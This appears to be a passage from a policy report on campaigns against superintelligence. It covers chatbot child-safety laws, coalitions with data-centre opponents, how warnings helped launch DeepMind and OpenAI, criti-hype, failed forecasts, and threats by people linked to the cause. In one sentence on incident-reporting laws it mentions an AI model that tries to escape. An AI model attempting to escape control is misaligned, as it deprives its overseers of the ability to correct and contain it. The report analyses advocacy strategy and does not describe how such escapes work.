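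In October 2025 California adopted SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly to take a break. The governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. The following month Character.AI, which the Setzer family had sued, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

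Much of the public supported going further. Toscano and Stone found that about 80 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 63 per cent of registered voters opposed children having AI companions, though some would allow exceptions. They also described a congressional candidate to people, randomly assigning the candidate's party and one of three positions on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support if they favoured liability for harm to children. People can't reliably predict how they will vote, but random assignment makes it likely that the position caused the difference in support.

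These child-safety measures are close to the shallow victories that Trippenbach and colleagues worried about. A reminder to take a break doesn't make a more powerful model safer. Liability might, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to test its products first, but fines can't be enforced after a disaster that leaves no survivors.

### Campaigns that join the two

Campaigners could try to combine the two kinds of demand, as several did in 2026. PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, and unions and religious groups endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Axios observed that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. Campaigners against superintelligence therefore have many possible allies who were already angry at the same companies.

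In return, campaigners worried about superintelligence have to raise that concern later. The script that Engagious recommends covers jobs, data centres, children, privacy and human misuse of AI before the threat from AI acting on its own. None of the six policies at the end of the script would stop a company from building a superintelligence. A coalition that starts with electricity bills may never get to the full argument that MIRI considers essential.

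Opponents of data centres would complicate their campaign if they argued that AI was going to kill everyone. At present they can welcome a neighbour who uses ChatGPT every day and just doesn't want a large building at the end of the road. Such neighbours might leave if the campaign made that argument. A council also needs reasons that planning law allows it to consider, and a forecast about superintelligence is unlikely to be one.

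Unions can easily agree with PauseAI that companies are going too fast, but a complete halt is harder for them to support. So much investment now depends on AI that a halt might cause a recession, and a union would then have to choose between preventing the distant loss of everyone's lives and saving its members' jobs this year.

Partners may also stop working together after a victory. Plans accompanying New York's moratorium would make developers of very large data centres contribute to grid upgrades. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires developers to provide financial guarantees to receive certain tax incentives. A resident who joined because of electricity bills could be satisfied with such terms and stop campaigning. PauseAI could be satisfied by a ban on training more powerful models, even if the data centre near that resident kept running existing ones.

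Senator Sanders's draft moratorium from March would last until Congress passes an AI safety law. This is an attempt to keep local opponents and campaigners against superintelligence together by making each group depend on the other's demand. Local opponents would get their halt at once, and the campaigners would gain leverage because the industry would have a strong reason to want the law passed. New York's moratorium, by contrast, can end once officials have finished studying the grid, water and air, even if Congress has done nothing about AI.

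Some partners could agree on a demand that helps them all. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents and allow independent tests might protect a teenager using a chatbot and also reveal a model that tries to escape. It would not help someone who lives beside a noisy building, and it falls far short of a ban. But it would probably attract more partners than a ban, because each would have to accept less of what the others believe.

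### Five tests of readiness

The cases in this report suggest five tests of whether an idea is ready for a public campaign. The tests are original to this report, and no researcher has checked them against a larger set of campaigns.

Campaigners should be able to state their demand in one sentence and name the person or body that can grant it. They need a visible sign of the problem, such as an earlier event or a small example of the danger. They also need a decision that somebody could plausibly make in the next year or two, and messengers whom the audience has reason to believe. The table applies these tests to six campaigns, with the result of each.

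| Campaign | One-sentence demand | Named decision-maker | Visible sign | Decision within reach | Credible messengers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the Moon Treaty, 1979–80 | Yes: do not sign | Yes: the US government | Partly: a treaty text, but no lunar mines | Yes: officials only had to refuse | Partly: unpaid enthusiasts and a paid lawyer | The United States did not sign |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–83 | Yes: both sides stop testing, making and deploying weapons | Yes: two governments | Yes: existing warheads and the memory of Hiroshima | Partly: local votes, but not the freeze itself | Yes: among them a retired admiral | Huge public support, no freeze |
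| Against grey goo, from 2000 | Partly: give up dangerous research | No | No | No | Partly: a famous engineer, whom other experts disputed | Nobody gave up the research |
| Asteroid search, 1991–2010 | Yes: find the large ones | Yes: Congress and NASA | Yes: a comet hitting Jupiter | Yes: a few million dollars a year | Yes: astronomers | Astronomers found 90 per cent |
| Superintelligence ban, from 2023 | Yes, but people dispute the definition | Partly: national governments, which would have to agree | Partly: the Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes: leading AI researchers | No ban by December 2026 |
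| Data-centre moratorium, 2026 | Yes: stop building here for now | Yes: a council, governor or local electorate | Yes: existing data centres | Yes: a scheduled vote | Yes: neighbours | Many local limits and one state moratorium |

The asteroid search passes every test, although nobody alive had seen a large asteroid hit the Earth. Its supporters began with a scenario as frightening as any in this report and asked for telescopes. A campaign on a scenario can therefore be as ready as one on a building if its supporters can find a modest decision that would help. Astronomers were lucky to have an obvious first step in a survey. The equivalent for superintelligence is less clear, since counting the companies trying to build it wouldn't make anybody much safer.

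The freeze did almost as well on the tests and drew enormous crowds, but it never became policy. The tests seem better at predicting whether people will join a campaign than whether governments will meet its demands. A freeze needed two rival governments to agree, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need agreement from at least the United States and China. Grey goo does much worse on the tests than superintelligence, mainly because Joy never had a break-in to point to or an organisation to work with.

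Of the five tests, whether a campaign had a decision within reach best matches the results. The three campaigns that had one got most of what they wanted, and the other two did not. But this is partly hindsight, because a decision looks much more reachable after somebody has won it. Jerry Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was already lost when the L5 Society's board voted to fight the Moon Treaty, so somebody scoring that campaign in August 1979 might well have answered "No" on this test.

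The same mistake is possible with the superintelligence ban. If Congress took up Sanders and Casar's bill, American campaigners would at least have a vote to try to win, but the Chinese government would still have to decide for itself.

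## What side effects does publicity for a futurist scenario have?

Campaigners against superintelligence can't choose who hears their warnings, and some of the people who took the warnings most seriously went on to found companies that are now trying to build it. Sociologists had explained how warnings can have this kind of effect years before any of those companies existed.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

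Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and other European researchers developed the sociology of expectations, which Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The field's main idea is that people act on a forecast before it turns out right or wrong, and their actions can help make it come true.

The process starts when somebody promises that a technology is possible and will be important. Once enough people repeat the promise, investors and officials begin to plan for the technology, and researchers can use the promise to raise money and find allies. Researchers who accept the money then have to deliver. Competitors who notice this activity may not know whether the promise is sound, but they start their own projects so they won't be left behind if it is. Those projects make the promise look more believable.

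*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) explains that expectations matter especially before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful. But people also have to be able to deliver what was promised. O'Neill's space colonies attracted money, allies and a NASA study, but none has been built.

### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind, the London company that became part of Google, went through all of these steps. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build AGI, when few investors would have considered the idea. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

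The Singularity Summit was one of the few places where people did not. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, helped pay for it, and Hassabis spoke there in 2010 about how neuroscience could help build AGI. DeepMind's podcast notes list the talk.

Hassabis has described how he won Thiel over. According to Business Insider (2023), he prepared for a year before going to a party at Thiel's home. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are valued equally but have quite different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding.

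Other accounts explain how Hassabis got to the party. According to Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, places the meeting with Thiel at the conference. These versions are compatible if the party took place around the time of the Summit. DeepMind and Hassabis have described the talk and the chess conversation, so those are well established. Yudkowsky's introduction is likely but depends on other people's accounts.

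Thiel's money committed the founders to a project that needed far more of it. According to a LessWrong review of the same book, Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream to invest again. Jaan Tallinn, who later backed ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence, also invested. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising, and in 2014 he and his partners sold DeepMind to Google for more than $500 million. The sale put one of the world's richest companies behind an idea from a conference for enthusiasts, which frightened people who had been listening to the warnings.

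### A rival founded out of fear

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which calls superhuman machines "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His argument closely follows Bostrom's, and he adds that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

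Three months later Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who had also recommended the book. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American project to build the atomic bomb, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they founded OpenAI with several others that year.

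Musk told much the same story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, a founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists.

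That account is probably too simple. Musk wanted the jury to believe that he had acted for the public good, and OpenAI maintains that he left after failing to get majority ownership and full control. The emails are better evidence because nobody wrote them for a jury. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The next year two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all three feared Hassabis might create, and told him that the company structure Musk wanted could make Musk the dictator.

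Altman also credited Yudkowsky, posting on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding when AGI was far from respectable, and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that quotes the post in full, reads it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been accusing Altman of endangering everybody. That may well be right, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of someone who built none of the systems. But Altman was there when OpenAI was started, and what he said about it agrees with what he wrote in 2015.

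### Would companies have built it anyway?

One objection is that companies would have raced to build AI even without warnings, because it is extremely valuable. Thiel's investment in DeepMind was less than 0.5% of what Google paid for the company four years later. Google also had its own AI team, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

OpenAI soon behaved like other businesses too. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In an October 2022 email quoted on Willison's blog, he told the board that he wanted to release a fairly capable model that people could run on their own computers, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". That is an ordinary reason to release a product and doesn't depend on any belief about the end of the world.

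Musk's behaviour is also consistent with this reply. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the court that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, operates for profit. ABC News reported that the judge had already remarked to the lawyers that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

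Commercial motives explain the size of the race much better than they explain how it began. In 2010 there was no obvious money in AGI, and DeepMind found its first backer among people who went to conferences about the singularity. OpenAI's founders started with a fear of Google rather than a product to sell, and their company later released ChatGPT, which set off the race among everyone else. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve if researchers trained larger models on more data, and fell behind as a result. Without OpenAI, DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, might have taken longer to learn how well this approach worked.

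Publicity probably sped up the pursuit of superintelligence, though nobody knows by how much. The DeepMind case is weaker evidence than the OpenAI case that warnings had this effect, because the Summit offered hope as well as fear and Thiel may have been responding to the hope. Perhaps the warnings mainly changed who leads the field. Someone who thinks AI was coming anyway may prefer companies whose founders had at least read Bostrom to ones whose founders had never considered the danger.

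### The belief that nobody can stop it

Altman's email contains a forecast that helps to make itself true. Suppose two laboratories both believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Each rates the harm at 10 if it builds the machine itself, 30 if its rival does, and zero if neither does. It rates its own machine as less harmful because it trusts its own caution. A laboratory that holds back faces an expected harm of 30 multiplied by the chance that its rival builds. If both put that chance at one in four, the expected harm from holding back is 7.5, which is less than the 10 from building, so neither builds. If both have read that the machine is inevitable and put the chance close to one, the expected harm from holding back is almost 30, so both build, even though their harm ratings are the same as before.

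These numbers are invented, and real companies also consider profits, but the example shows why a campaigner should be careful with the word "inevitable". Vinge's 1993 argument against forbidding automation uses the same reasoning, and a reader can take it as a reason to despair or to hurry.

There is less evidence about fatalism among ordinary people. In Schofield and Pavelchak's study, people felt less able to influence events after watching *The Day After*, and the Minnesota truck driver who talked to the Associated Press about *The Terminator* saw nothing he could do to control AI. But tens of thousands of people reportedly signed up to PauseAI in the days after Coxon's resignation post, so an alarming message evidently doesn't stop everyone from acting, especially when there is a group to join.

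### Critics who believe the advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks that alarmed critics often do an industry's publicity for it. In a 2021 essay he called this "criti-hype". The critic accepts a company's boasts about what its product can do but warns that the results will be horrible. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In that example, Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and critics who warn about Meta's "mind-control ray" repeat that claim to investors.

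Vice applied the charge to AI in a podcast episode with Vinsel, remarking that predictions of ruin are what people tell you "when they're selling something". This accusation is somewhat different and easier to answer, because many of the people giving the warnings sell nothing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began speaking freely about the danger. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he was proud that one of his former students had fired Sam Altman, a remark unlikely to promote OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024, in *Fortune*). MIRI and PauseAI want governments to forbid the next generation of AI products.

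But this reply doesn't refute Vinsel's point, because a critic with nothing to sell can still repeat a salesman's claims. The important question is whether the claims are true. In 2021 it was reasonable to suspect that companies were exaggerating what AI would soon do, but the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 showed that a critic who had warned of such an event in 2021 was not exaggerating. Vinsel's criticism still applies to warnings based only on a press release, and critics could avoid it by asking who has tested the product.

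*Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a broader complaint Vinsel has since made, that many academics who denounce technology's harms study whatever new invention is attracting attention, even when hardly anyone uses it yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction did not distract readers from present harms, can't settle this because they tested newspaper readers, not academics. Vinsel's complaint resembles Nordmann's worry about ethicists and has the same weakness. By this standard, AI was a poor choice of subject until quite recently, but the people who chose it anyway had a head start once it was widely used.

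### What a missed date costs

People who publicise a scenario usually assume that a failed forecast will make the public trust them less. The best evidence for this comes from tornado warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where forecasters had issued more false alarms, other things being equal. A typical rise in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths, probably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens.

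Such an effect is harder to find for futurist scenarios. Tornado warnings come several times a year and residents soon know whether they were right, but someone who reads that the singularity will arrive in 2045 may have forgotten the article by then. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes scientists and the scholars who study them as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment", though he admits that this picture may be exaggerated. Drexler lost his standing among scientists more because of his methods and fame than because of any date. Kurzweil kept his audience for two decades while critics disputed his scores.

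Opponents can quote a missed date, as *The Guardian*'s reviewer did with Yudkowsky's old deadline of 2010. They will soon do the same with *AI 2027* if its year passes quietly, and Kokotajlo's remark that he already thought the date slightly early will probably reach fewer people than the title. Warnings also have a disadvantage that promises don't, because if people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm.

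The last few years have mostly favoured people whose forecasts of AI capabilities once sounded foolish. In 2011 Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. In 2023 TIME reported that others were coming round to his view. In June 2026 Hassabis said that people would look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A month later Altman said that the singularity had arrived.

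The sceptics have done worse. Aaronson has changed his mind, and Naam's 2014 description of AI as a collection of specialised systems is now useless. But not all the early believers were right. Good expected his machine before 2000, and Yudkowsky aimed for 2010 at the latest. People who expected powerful AI sometime in the first half of this century look much better than those who put it off indefinitely, but those who named an early year look careless.

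Being right about one kind of forecast also doesn't make someone right about another. Machines have become so capable that it is more urgent to ask whether they will kill everyone, but their capability doesn't answer the question. Altman and Yudkowsky both took superhuman machines seriously long before most people did, yet they disagree about whether anyone should build them now.

### Making enemies

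Warnings about superintelligence also helped create an opposing camp, whose members call themselves accelerationists. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that opens with the claim "We are being lied to". A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned after a few days. Fortune (2023) described the event as part of a quarrel between accelerationists and people worried about AI's dangers, although the board had not fully explained its reasons.

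The language has since become stranger. Thiel, who had supported Yudkowsky's conference, gave a series of private lectures on the Antichrist in September 2025. Gizmodo described recordings in which he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

Among the wider public, party politics may matter more than theology. In YouGov's surveys, liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives have not. This split may come partly from publicity, from Trump calling the danger a hoax, or from liberals' dislike of the billionaires who run AI companies, but the surveys can't separate these causes.

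Politicians and campaigners still cross party lines on this issue more than on most. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same statement against superintelligence, and Ted Cruz found Coxon's warning as frightening as many Democrats did. That could change quickly if Sanders's bill becomes the best-known proposal and Republicans come to see a ban as his idea.

### Threats and violence

A few people with some connection to the cause have been accused of threats or violence. *Wired* reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a former member of StopAI. The group said that he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money, that it had alerted the police and the AI companies, and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

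In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then making threats at OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man had joined its online forum but had no role in the organisation.

Two cases are far too few to show that warnings of extinction make people violent, and tens of thousands of people have joined these groups without hurting anyone. But a campaign that tells people everyone they love will die should expect a few unstable listeners to wrongly conclude that violence is justified. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on rogue data centres was about governments enforcing a treaty. A private attack on one executive wouldn't do that, because the other companies would carry on, and campaigners would have to spend their next interviews talking about the attacker.
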